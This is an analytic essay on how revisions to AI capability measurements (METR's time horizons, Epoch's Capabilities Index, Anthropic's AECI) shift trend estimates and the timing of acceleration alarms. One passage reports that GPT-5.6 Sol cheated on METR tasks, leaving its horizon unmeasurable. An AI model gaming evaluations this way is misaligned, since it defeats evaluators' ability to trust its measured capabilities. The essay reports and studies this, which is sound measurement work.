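METR could correct the penalty error without rerunning any models, because the correction used recorded passes and fails. Scoring a model on a new task requires running it, so if a company has withdrawn a model, no one can find out how it would have done on the 73 tasks that METR added in January.

This is one reason why METR re-estimated only 14 models. Another is that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR used Vivaria to run the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before those models were withdrawn. The new series therefore contains results from both systems, and the two-model comparison above is between GPT-4 measured on Vivaria and Opus 4.5 measured on the newer system.

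An analyst can look up the series METR published in December 2025, but nobody can recreate it on the new tasks with all 33 models. BEA can usually apply a new definition of output to old records, but there are no records of an AI model's performance on tasks it never attempted. The best substitute is to refit the saved results using only the tasks common to both suites. This would compare every model on the same tasks, but it would leave out most of the long tasks that METR added to measure the strongest models.

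Even a model that is still available may get a different result when it is retested. The LessWrong post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that some tasks rely on websites, which change over time. Such a task can become easier or harder after METR has timed people on it, while its recorded length stays the same.

### The 16-hour limit and the update of November 2026

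By early 2026 the expanded suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It described the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, but its data file lists 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Someone who fits a trend to the file therefore treats a lower limit as a measurement.

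OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is missing from METR's series because the model cheated on tasks, and METR does not consider any of its three horizon estimates for the model a robust measurement. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out and more than 270 hours if they counted as success. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes roughly 1,200 days before METR's June 2026 report, so these estimates imply doubling times of 158, 117 and fewer than 99 days, respectively.

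Longer tasks take a lot of work to build. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* estimates that METR's existing human times took several researcher-years of work, and expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length. The commenter adds that most tasks over 16 hours are not fully self-contained, which makes them less suitable for this kind of test.

METR's log had no further entries by October. The next revision came on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but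 models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Because the tasks changed again, any difference between this trend and the earlier ones reflects both newer models and a new way of measuring. The original chart, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America writes that it showed them doubling every four months, which is the rate since 2023 in the January 2026 version.

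## The Epoch Capabilities Index: an index whose past scores change

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. A single benchmark rarely shows a long trend, because most become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The index links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both. All the scores come from one joint calculation, so a new result for one model can change another model's score even if nobody has retested that other model.

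### How the joint fit works

Until November 2026, Epoch calculated the index with a logistic curve, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* still uses for separate scores in fields such as math:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Unlike METR, which bases its similar curve on human working times, Epoch has to infer the difficulty of each benchmark from the same scores that it uses to rate the models.

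An invented example shows how testing one model can change another's score. Model A has a capability of 130 and scores 80% on a benchmark with an α of 0.1, so the benchmark's difficulty is 130 − ln(4)/0.1, or 116.1. Model B, an older model, scored 50% on the same benchmark, so its capability is also 116.1. Later, the curators test model N, whose results on other benchmarks give it a capability of 140, and it also scores 80%. This result alone implies a difficulty of 126.1. If α and the capabilities of A and N stay fixed, a difficulty of 118.9 gives the smallest squared error. Model B's capability therefore rises by 2.8 points, although the model wasn't retested. In the full fit, α and the capabilities of A and N would also change, as would the difficulty of every other benchmark used to test these models.

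The scores determine only the differences between models, so Epoch has to choose a scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If these two models have raw capabilities C₁ and C₂, a model with raw capability C gets

ECI = 130 + 20·(C − C₁)/(C₂ − C₁).

Suppose C₁ is 2 and C₂ is 3. Models with raw capabilities of 1 and 3.5 then score 110 and 160. If new results lower C₂, GPT-5's raw capability, to 2.9, those scores become 108 and 163, while GPT-5 stays at 150. A change in an anchor model's raw capability therefore shows up in the other models' scores. It multiplies all differences between scores by the same factor, so it changes every growth rate but not the ratio between two growth rates or the date of a break in the trend.

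Points on the index have no natural meaning, but when it launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. According to Epoch AI, the best models improved by about 0.6 a year in the raw units of the underlying method, which is also the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That difference is about 13 points on the anchored scale.

The upper anchor has changed too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned the score of 150 to GPT-5 on medium reasoning, but by December 2025 that score was assigned to GPT-5 on high reasoning. If GPT-5 is more capable on the high setting, each point now represents a slightly larger difference in capability than it did at launch.

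### The scores of December 2025 and September 2026

Epoch AI published full tables of scores with two of its analyses. The first table covers models released up to December 2025. The second contains the data as of September 1, 2026.

| Model | Released | December 2025 vintage | September 2026 vintage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | November 2023 | 51.73 | 62.85 | +11.12 |
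| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 119.12 | 122.56 | +3.44 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.80 | 126.19 | +0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.00 | 130.00 | Fixed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 140.45 | 142.99 | +2.54 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 150.00 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
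| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Missing | 155.07 | Late entry |

Small differences between the columns may also arise because Epoch refitted the index for the first analysis with extra models from before 2023 that the public version leaves out. Epoch reports that this hardly changed the ranking. The largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd place.

The weakest models' scores changed most. Small models from 2023 that had scored below 100 typically rose by 3 to 6 points, and a few rose by much more. The curve is almost flat near zero, so benchmark scores there give little information about capability, and these models' estimates depend heavily on a few results. For Llama 3-70B, the uncertainty interval ran from 94 to 125 in the first vintage and from 117 to 126 in the second, and the revised score lies well inside both.

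Revisions to small models do not affect a frontier trend, but they would flatten a line fitted to all models, because most of the weak models are old. For the record-setting models in both tables, no score changed by more than 1.24 points, except for one model whose entry Epoch split in two.

Small revisions can change which model was ahead. In the first vintage, the best model at the end of 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro. In the second, it is GPT-5.2 Pro, which Epoch added later with a release date of December 11, 2025. The leader would have changed even without that addition, because re-estimation moved GPT-5.2 from 2 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to slightly ahead of it.

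Another record depends on a small difference in scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. In the September table, a version of GPT-4 Turbo dated January 25, 2024 scores 0.21 points less than GPT-4. If it scored just above GPT-4, GPT-4's lead would fall from 352 days to 317. Epoch labels that version "Nov 2023", and if it were also dated to the November release, the lead would be less than eight months.

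Epoch also changed release dates. It moved Mistral 7B from May 2024 back to September 2023, and the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from April 9, 2025 back to March 31. It split some records, including those for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, into separate versions.

New benchmarks keep causing revisions. The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, and Epoch added seven in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41, while *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with scores for 264 models. Each new benchmark adds comparisons between models to the joint fit, including old models if their results are available.

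### The break of April 2024

Epoch used the December 2025 vintage to test whether progress had sped up. It kept only the frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier one, which left 17 of 149. The first is Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, and the last is Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch then fitted the broken line described in the first section, trying 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. To estimate the uncertainty, it resampled the dataset many times, found the frontier again in each sample and repeated the fit.

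| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |

The evidence for a bend is fairly strong. AIC is 43.6 with the bend and 48.8 without it, and BIC is 47.0 with the bend and 50.4 without it (lower is better). These values imply that the bend reduces the squared error by 42%, well above the 28% needed for both criteria to favor it with 17 points. In 2,000 resampled versions of the frontier, AIC favored the bend 90% of the time and BIC about 80%.

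The date is much less certain, and its interval is 17 months long. Refitting Epoch's 17 points with the break on May 13 instead of April 8 raises the squared error by less than 1%. Moving the break to September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, raises the error by 15%.

Detecting an acceleration can be easier than determining when it began. In simulated data, Epoch could reliably detect a twofold speedup within two to three months. The estimated speedup in the real data is almost that large, but its possible starting dates span more than a year.

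A correction to the method barely changed the results. Epoch originally fitted the two pieces of the line separately, then shifted the second to meet the first. At a reader's suggestion, it fitted both pieces together, which allows a closer fit. The slopes changed by about 0.1 points a year, and the break moved from April 9 to April 8.

Epoch also compared the result with METR's time horizons, where it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. That comparison used METR's estimates from before the January 2026 revision.

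### What happens when Gemini 1.5 Pro moves

One of the 17 frontier points was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 24, 2024, with a score of 132.32. The later vintage lists two versions of this model, one from May with a score of 127.17 and one from September with a score of 132.69. The old record therefore seems to have combined the May date with results that mostly belonged to the September version.

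Neither version of Gemini 1.5 Pro is on the later frontier. The May version scores lower than GPT-4o, which came out a day earlier, and the September version scores lower than OpenAI's o1-mini, which came out 12 days earlier and scores 136.64. The best model of June 2024 is now Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score is fixed at 130.

The table below shows how this affects the break. Epoch published only the first row. The other rows come from applying the same broken-line method to Epoch's published scores, and their dates are approximate. The last three rows use September 2026 scores and dates for models from 2023 onwards, but keep the December 2025 scores for the four earlier models, which the later vintage omits.

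| Frontier data | Best break date | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 17 points | April 8, 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | May 13, 2024 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| All revised scores and dates | May 3, 2024 | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| The same, with GPT-5.2 Pro added | May 2, 2024 | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| The same, with four more models to June 2026 | April 30, 2024 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

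Replacing this one point moves the break by five weeks. Without the high score in May 2024, the frontier stays low for longer and then rises more steeply. The evidence for a break becomes slightly stronger, because the broken line now reduces the squared error by 46% instead of 42%.

The size of the shift depends partly on when companies released models. The original break is within a day of GPT-4 Turbo's release on April 9, and the new one falls on GPT-4o's release date, May 13. After the replacement, the two dates fit the data almost equally well, with a squared error of 141.3 for a break on April 9 and 140.6 for one on May 13.

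The other revisions partly reverse the shift. Lower scores for o3-pro and Gemini 3 Pro make the later part of the line less steep, which moves the break back to early May. Although GPT-5.2 Pro was the best model of 2025, it changes almost nothing because its score is very close to the existing line. Half a year of further releases moves the break by only a few more days. All five dates fall well within Epoch's interval.

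The four models from before 2023 matter much more to the break date, and their scores are among the least certain. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, runs from 94 to 127, and Epoch warns against relying on point estimates from that period. Epoch found that its conclusions did not change substantially without these models, and the acceleration does remain. But without them, GPT-4 is the only frontier model before February 2024. A line can pass through a single point at any slope, so every break date between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus's in February 2024 fits equally well.

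The public September 2026 vintage starts in 2023, so nobody can repeat the original test on that vintage alone. The later scores are more precise, but the change in coverage removes evidence about the date.

### Why the later analysis starts in September 2024

Epoch's September 2026 analysis divides progress at a different point. It fits one line to 10 record-setting models without reasoning and another to 13 with it. The first line rises by 6 points a year. The second starts on September 12, 2024, when o1-mini and o1-preview were released, and rises by 14 points a year.

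Epoch assigned each model to a group and fitted a separate line to each group, so it did not estimate this date. For simplicity, it classed every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, with seven listed exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Comparing April with September 2024 therefore means comparing an estimated break with the first release in a category.

The two designs also rest on different assumptions. The broken line can change slope but not jump, while the separate lines can overlap and start at different levels. On September 12, 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, a gap of nearly 5 points. A broken line can only represent such a jump as faster growth, and fitting it may move the bend earlier.

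The separate lines are less sensitive to the Gemini redating, because it shifts points along the non-reasoning line without moving the boundary between the groups. With the later scores, the non-reasoning line rises by 6.4 points a year. Restoring the old Gemini 1.5 Pro record, which removes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the September version of Gemini from the list of records, lowers the rise to 6.3 points a year.

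Epoch had tested the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models before using it. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with an estimated break and several smooth accelerating curves. It fitted each curve to early data, measured its errors on later data and repeated this as it added observations. Separate lines for the two groups did best overall on ECI, METR's time horizons and a math index.

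But several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. It also cautions that the division is not clean. Developers began using more computation when models answer, and more reinforcement learning in training, at around the same time. The test supports using the division to predict scores, but it does not establish that growth changed in September.

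Because all of the early data in that comparison came from current vintages, it was a pseudo-real-time test.

### Errors in a math benchmark

The benchmarks in the index can contain mistakes. One of them, FrontierMath, is a set of very hard, original math problems. On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, staff corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

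| Part of FrontierMath | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest problems) | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Wrong answer keys can affect strong models more than weak ones. Suppose a strong model solves 90% of the problems and a weak one 10%, but a fifth of the answer keys are wrong. Their recorded scores are then 72% and 8%. On the logistic scale, ln(s/(1 − s)) for a score s, the strong model loses 1.25 units and the weak one 0.25. Correcting the keys would widen the gap and, if the strong model is newer, steepen the trend. Epoch's changelog does not break down the errors by type, so their actual effect on past scores may have differed.

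The index's current list of benchmarks includes both the old and new versions, each with its own difficulty. Models tested only on the old version can therefore stay in the fit, but the old errors still influence the scores. A model tested on both versions also has two results from largely the same problems, which gives this kind of math extra weight.

### The change of November 2026

The latest revision, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 4, 2026, changed the statistical method behind every score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change.

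The Bayesian method calculates a probability distribution for each capability and difficulty, whereas the old method found a single best set of values. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's published score is now the mean of its distribution, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The method uses only benchmark results and does not assume that newer models or those with more training compute are better.

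Epoch also changed which models qualify for the index. A model used to need results on at least four benchmarks. Now at least four of its results must lie between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for differences between benchmarks. This excludes models whose results are almost all near the top or bottom, where they provide little information about capability. The rule could also delay adding a very strong new model until harder benchmarks are available.

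The new method models scores with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 but not 0 or 1 themselves. Epoch therefore replaces a score of 100% with 99.9% and a score of zero with 0.1%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

The value that Epoch substitutes for a perfect score can change how much that result affects the estimates of a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. The formula for the beta distribution includes a power of 1 − s, where s is the score. Epoch uses 99.9%, which makes 1 − s equal to 0.001, whereas 99.99% would make it 0.0001. The strongest models, which define the frontier, are the most likely to get perfect scores.

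Some older models now have much lower scores than they did in September. Epoch AI's *Phi-2*, a page about a small Microsoft model, gives recent scores for that model and three others from 2023. The page is undated, but it must be newer than the September table because it lists a best score of 173, far above any in that table.

| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 | Later page |
|---|---|---|---|
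| Phi-1.5 | 84.89 | 90.72 | 69 |
| Phi-2 | 105.99 | 107.41 | 97 |
| Yi 6B | 102.20 | 104.20 | 95 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 117.15 | 118.21 | 113 |

All four rose between the first two vintages, then fell by more than they had gained. The new method is the likely cause, although new benchmarks may have contributed. On average, these models are about 45% further below 130 than they were in September. Stretching the whole scale uniformly cannot explain this, because the two anchors stay 20 points apart.

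If the older frontier models' scores fell in the same way, the estimated acceleration would shrink. A rough test is to increase every distance below 130 by 45% among the 17 revised frontier points in the earlier table. Growth before a break on May 13, 2024 then rises to about 12 points a year, while growth afterwards stays near 16. Adding the break reduces the squared error by only 9%, too little to justify it under either information criterion. But frontier models such as GPT-4 were scored on different benchmarks from the four in this table, and their scores may have changed much less. Refitting the frontier with Epoch's new scores would settle the question, but it would also require new estimates for the models from before 2023.

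The change also complicates comparisons at the top of the scale. *The Epoch Brief* reported on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The trend line from September predicts about 168 for a record-setting model in early November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. But Epoch fitted that line to scores from the old method, so comparing the new record with it mixes any improvement in the models with the effect of the new method.

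## Testing an AI trend alarm on the data that existed at the time

Anthropic already monitors its Claude models for a change of trend. It keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, and publishes results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic fits a two-piece line to the scores over time and divides the slope after the break by the slope before it. A slope ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic joins them to Epoch's public data, but so few results link the two sets that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

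Anthropic compares its progress with a threshold of sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show such an acceleration. Three weeks earlier, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had described the model's effect on research as in line with current trends. A comparison with current trends cannot serve as an alarm, because a model can be in line with a trend that has become steeper.

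### Four slope ratios from related data

METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table compares that estimate with earlier ones.

| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the break date |
| Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 |
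| METR, with newer internal models, November 2026 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The April range comes from *Section 2*, another page of the same online summary. The Haiku figure comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two ratios. With a threshold of 2, the April data would set off an alarm for only some break dates.

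Mowshowitz attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to the newer internal models that METR included. A few late points can have this effect because they are far from the break. If the line before the break is fixed, the slope after it is

b = Σ t·y / Σ t²

where t is the time since the break and y is the gain in score since then. In an invented example, scores rose by 15 points a year before the break. Three public models then gained 6, 12.5 and 19 points after 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 years. The new slope is 25 points a year, a ratio of 1.7. Adding an unreleased model with a gain of 31 points after one year raises the slope to 28 and the ratio to 1.9. That one model has more than half of the total weight.

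The date of an unreleased model matters as much as its score. If an analyst first dates the fourth model by its internal use and later changes the date to that of its public release, three months after the internal use, the ratio falls back to 1.7.

METR's ratio also depends on the shape of the fitted line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a steeper slope. This gave a slope ratio of 1.63, or 1.69 if the steeper slope began ten weeks after the early version of that model. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone fit a single jump with no lasting change in slope, so outsiders had less evidence of an acceleration than METR did.

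The lower ratio for all developers could have several explanations. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If so, METR's comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025 already includes much of OpenAI's faster growth, which would lower the ratio for the whole industry.

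Another weakness of a rule based only on record-setting models is that releases that fall back to the old trend cannot switch off the alarm. This weakness appeared after Mythos Preview. A comment on the LessWrong post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's figures for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the trend before Mythos Preview, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 did not set a record, so it had no direct effect on the slope ratio.

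Later judgments can also change whether an alarm should have gone off. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that view on November 5, just over 16 weeks later.

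### Replaying a rule

A replay is a real-time test with a written record. The analyst carries it out in four steps.

1. Write down the rule before looking at its results. It needs a measure, a selection of models, a starting date, a threshold and a method for choosing any break date.
2. Run the rule on each archived vintage in order, using only the figures in that vintage.
3. Log the publication date of each vintage on which an alarm starts or stops. For each change, rerun the new vintage with only the models from the previous one. If the alarm still changes, revisions were enough to cause it.
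4. Score the log against a vintage chosen in advance.

The first step prevents a common kind of hindsight. In a discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a commenter looked at the plotted data and suggested that the break could be as late as mid-2024 if that better matched prior beliefs. This may be a reasonable way to explain past progress, but a replay cannot use it because those beliefs may come from later events.

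The test also needs a fixed comparison period. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's comparison was with a 19-month average.

Three scores summarize the log:

Detection delay = date of the alarm − date of the change in the scoring vintage

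False-alarm rate = days with a false alarm ÷ all days without a real change

Reversal rate = alarms undone by revision ÷ all alarms that a later vintage can check

Counting days instead of vintages suits AI data because METR has sometimes published two updates in a week and at other times none for months. A revision counts as undoing an alarm if the rule no longer fires on a later vintage, using only reference dates up to the last one available when the alarm started.

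A correct alarm can still be reversed. Suppose an alarm goes off when both information criteria favor a break. On the productivity vintages discussed earlier, it first goes off in January 2001, about three years after the 1998 break shown in the January 2004 vintage. The alarm was correct but late, and it also counts as reversed because revisions later removed the evidence that triggered it.

### An alarm at 150 days

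The next rule fires when METR's estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 falls below 150 days. The estimate was 165 days in Time Horizon 1.0 and 131 days in Time Horizon 1.1, published on January 29, 2026, so the rule fired only on the newer version.

METR had added no record-setting model between its December update and that day, so the third step of the replay shows that METR's revision alone caused the alarm. The alarm went off on the day METR published new measurements of old models, so its date is not evidence that AI progress changed in January.

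A pseudo-real-time test gives a very different date. The table below uses seven record-setting models for which METR published horizons in both versions: two releases of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each row is a straight-line fit to the logarithms of the horizons up to the model named.

| Last model included | Release date | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
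|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 220 days | 176 days |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 186 days | 144 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 176 days | 133 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 165 days | 131 days |

The last row matches METR's own estimates, although METR used more models. The rule fires with o3 in April 2025 on the revised version 1.1 values, but it never fires on the version 1.0 values that people had in 2025. Someone who tested it only on version 1.1 would conclude that it gave a warning 288 days earlier than it could have.

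The score depends on which vintage the analyst treats as true. Under version 1.1, the alarm was correct but 288 days late, while under version 1.0 it was false, because the doubling time never fell below 150 days. Croushore's advice to use the last vintage before a major redefinition favors version 1.0, since METR had changed the tasks. But METR considers the new tasks better, so version 1.1 is the better choice for a user who wants to know how fast models are improving on them. Both choices are defensible, but the analyst has to make one before scoring the rule.

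The alarm has lasted so far. METR's estimate was 129 days in October 2026, after it had corrected the curve fitting and added newer models. But the exact threshold matters. A 130-day rule would not have fired in January but would have by October. A 150-day rule based on models released since 2024 would have fired even on version 1.0, where the doubling time for those models was 109 days.

The replay can show what caused an alarm, but it covers too few vintages to show how well the rule would work in future. The 150-day threshold lies between two estimates that were already known, so choosing it involved hindsight. The replay also produced only one alarm, which was not reversed. With a sample of one, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 95%, using a 95% confidence limit.

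### Fitting equations to first releases

Economists have several ways to allow for revisions. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2003), in *The Use and Abuse of Real-Time Data in Economic Forecasting*, argue against the usual practice of fitting a forecasting equation to the newest vintage. They recommend fitting it to past figures as they stood when newly released, because a forecaster has to put newly released figures into the equation.

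Let y be the outcome to be forecast and x the indicator. The usual equation and the alternative are

y(t+1) = a + b·x(t, V) + e

y(t+1) = a + b·x(t, t) + e

where V is the newest vintage and x(t, t) is the figure available at time t. The difference affects b. With as much noise as in the earlier numerical example, a b of 1 on revised data becomes 0.8 on first releases. A forecaster who fits the equation to revised data and then uses a first release will overreact by a quarter.

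The method assumes that future first releases will be as reliable as past ones. It also needs enough first releases, all measured in the same way, to estimate the equation.

*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* shows how an AI series can break the last condition. The post predicts METR's time horizons from AECI scores. For the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of 25, and the scores of older models shifted slightly. Refitting the equation lowered the predicted horizon from 18.8 to 15.4 hours for Opus 4.7 and from 40.3 to 33.8 hours for Mythos Preview.

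To follow Koenig and colleagues, the analyst would instead pair each model's horizon with the AECI score from that model's system card. This would work if the later changes only removed random errors. But if the smaller set of evaluations shifted the whole scale, the equation would combine scores in different units. In that case, it is safer to refit everything on one vintage, as the post does.

First releases are even less suitable for fitting a trend line. METR's first releases up to December 2025 are based on the old tasks, and later ones on the new tasks. The slope of a line through all of them would partly reflect the change of tasks rather than AI progress.

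### Modelling news and noise

Jacobs and van Norden (2011), in *Modeling Data Revisions*, allow a series to contain both news and noise. In simplified form, their model is

x(t, v) = x*(t) + n(t, v) + z(t, v)

where x* is the true value, n is the gap left by news that has not yet arrived, and z is measurement error. The news term is uncorrelated with the published figure and the noise term with the true value. The full model also describes how the true value changes over time and lets errors carry over between periods. A Kalman filter, a procedure that updates an estimate as each figure arrives, then gives the likely true value and its uncertainty.

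With only two vintages, simple variances can separate the two parts. Let p be the first figure and f the revised one, treated as the truth. If news and noise are independent,

variance of noise = var(p) − cov(p, f)

variance of news = var(f) − cov(p, f).

If both figures have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3, news and noise each have a variance of 1. The two regressions used earlier to test for news and noise both have a slope of 0.75, so the revision is neither pure news nor pure noise.

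METR's January 2026 revision does not fit the combined model either. Old and new horizons are available for the seven models above and Claude Opus 4. Measured in doublings, the old values have a variance of 4.6, the new values have a variance of 7.5, and their covariance is 5.8. The formula then gives a noise variance of −1.3, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

METR's revision stretched the scale by lowering the horizons of weak models and raising those of strong ones, so a regression of the new values on the old has a slope of 1.27. The slope would be 1 if the revision only added new information ("news"), and less than 1 if it only removed measurement error ("noise"). An analyst could add a term for stretching, but would have to estimate it from this one revision, and there is little reason to expect METR's next set of tasks to stretch the scale by the same amount.

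The sample would be too small even if the model fitted. With eight independent and normally distributed revisions, the standard error of an estimated variance is about half the variance. METR's revisions are not independent, because the same change of tasks affected them all. Jacobs and van Norden's method suits data such as GDP, for which many quarters go through a similar schedule of revisions.

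### Waiting for confirmation

A simpler remedy is to ignore figures until they have had time to settle. On day v, the rule would use x(t, v) only for t ≤ v − k, where k is the waiting period. This can delay detection by up to k more days, and it assumes that figures change less as they age.

AI data often do not follow this pattern. METR lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% almost three years after the model's release, and Epoch's largest revisions to its capability index were to weak models from 2023. Leaving out the newest models would not have protected the 150-day rule from such changes.

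It would have helped more to require agreement between the old and new methods. With d as the doubling time, this rule is

alarm if max(d_old, d_new) < 150 days,

with both estimates using the same models. In January 2026 the larger figure was 165, so there would have been no alarm. This check needs no model of past revisions and works with a single change of method. Its main limitation is that someone has to keep running the old method for a while. METR's version 1.0 series ends with models from November 2025, so it cannot confirm a later acceleration.

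Waiting for another record-setting model would have been quicker but less informative. METR added GPT-5.2 six days after the revision. Including it at its later published value of 5.9 hours leaves the seven-model estimate at about 130 days. This does little to confirm the alarm, because the fit still contains all the revised values that caused it.

Revisions are also a problem for monitoring tests such as those Zeileis and colleagues developed, because their stated false-alarm rate assumes that past data stay the same. Recalculating the sum of prediction errors from each revised vintage creates extra chances for the sum to cross the boundary, so the actual false-alarm rate may be higher than stated.

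### Sampling noise and revisions

For AECI, revisions matter little because the estimates are already so uncertain. Adding newer internal models raised the slope ratio by about 0.2, while METR's 95% interval is 1.3 wide. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that reasonable changes of method moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. In Epoch's index, revisions to one model moved the break date by five weeks, but the interval for that date was 17 months long.

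In METR's time horizons, the revision and the statistical error are closer in size. The old doubling time was 165 days, with a 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, which implies a standard error of about 0.13 on a natural log scale. The revision to 131 days was a change of 0.23 on that scale, or 1.8 standard errors. Adding the two as separate sources of uncertainty would partly double-count, because METR's interval already allows for a different choice of tasks.

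The rule can also include the interval. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, the old estimate gives a 22% chance that the doubling time was below 150 days, and the new estimate, with the same standard error, gives 86%. An alarm that required 95% would not have gone off with either estimate. This requirement protects against small revisions, but it would also delay a correct alarm.

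But sampling intervals don't account for some errors. Until March 2026, every refit behind METR's intervals contained the same unintended penalty, so more resampling could not have revealed it. Measuring more models would not have removed it either, because it affected all of them.

Sampling noise also cannot explain the 288-day difference between the two tests of the 150-day rule, because both tests use the same models and differ only in the values assigned to them.

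### What an archive has to record

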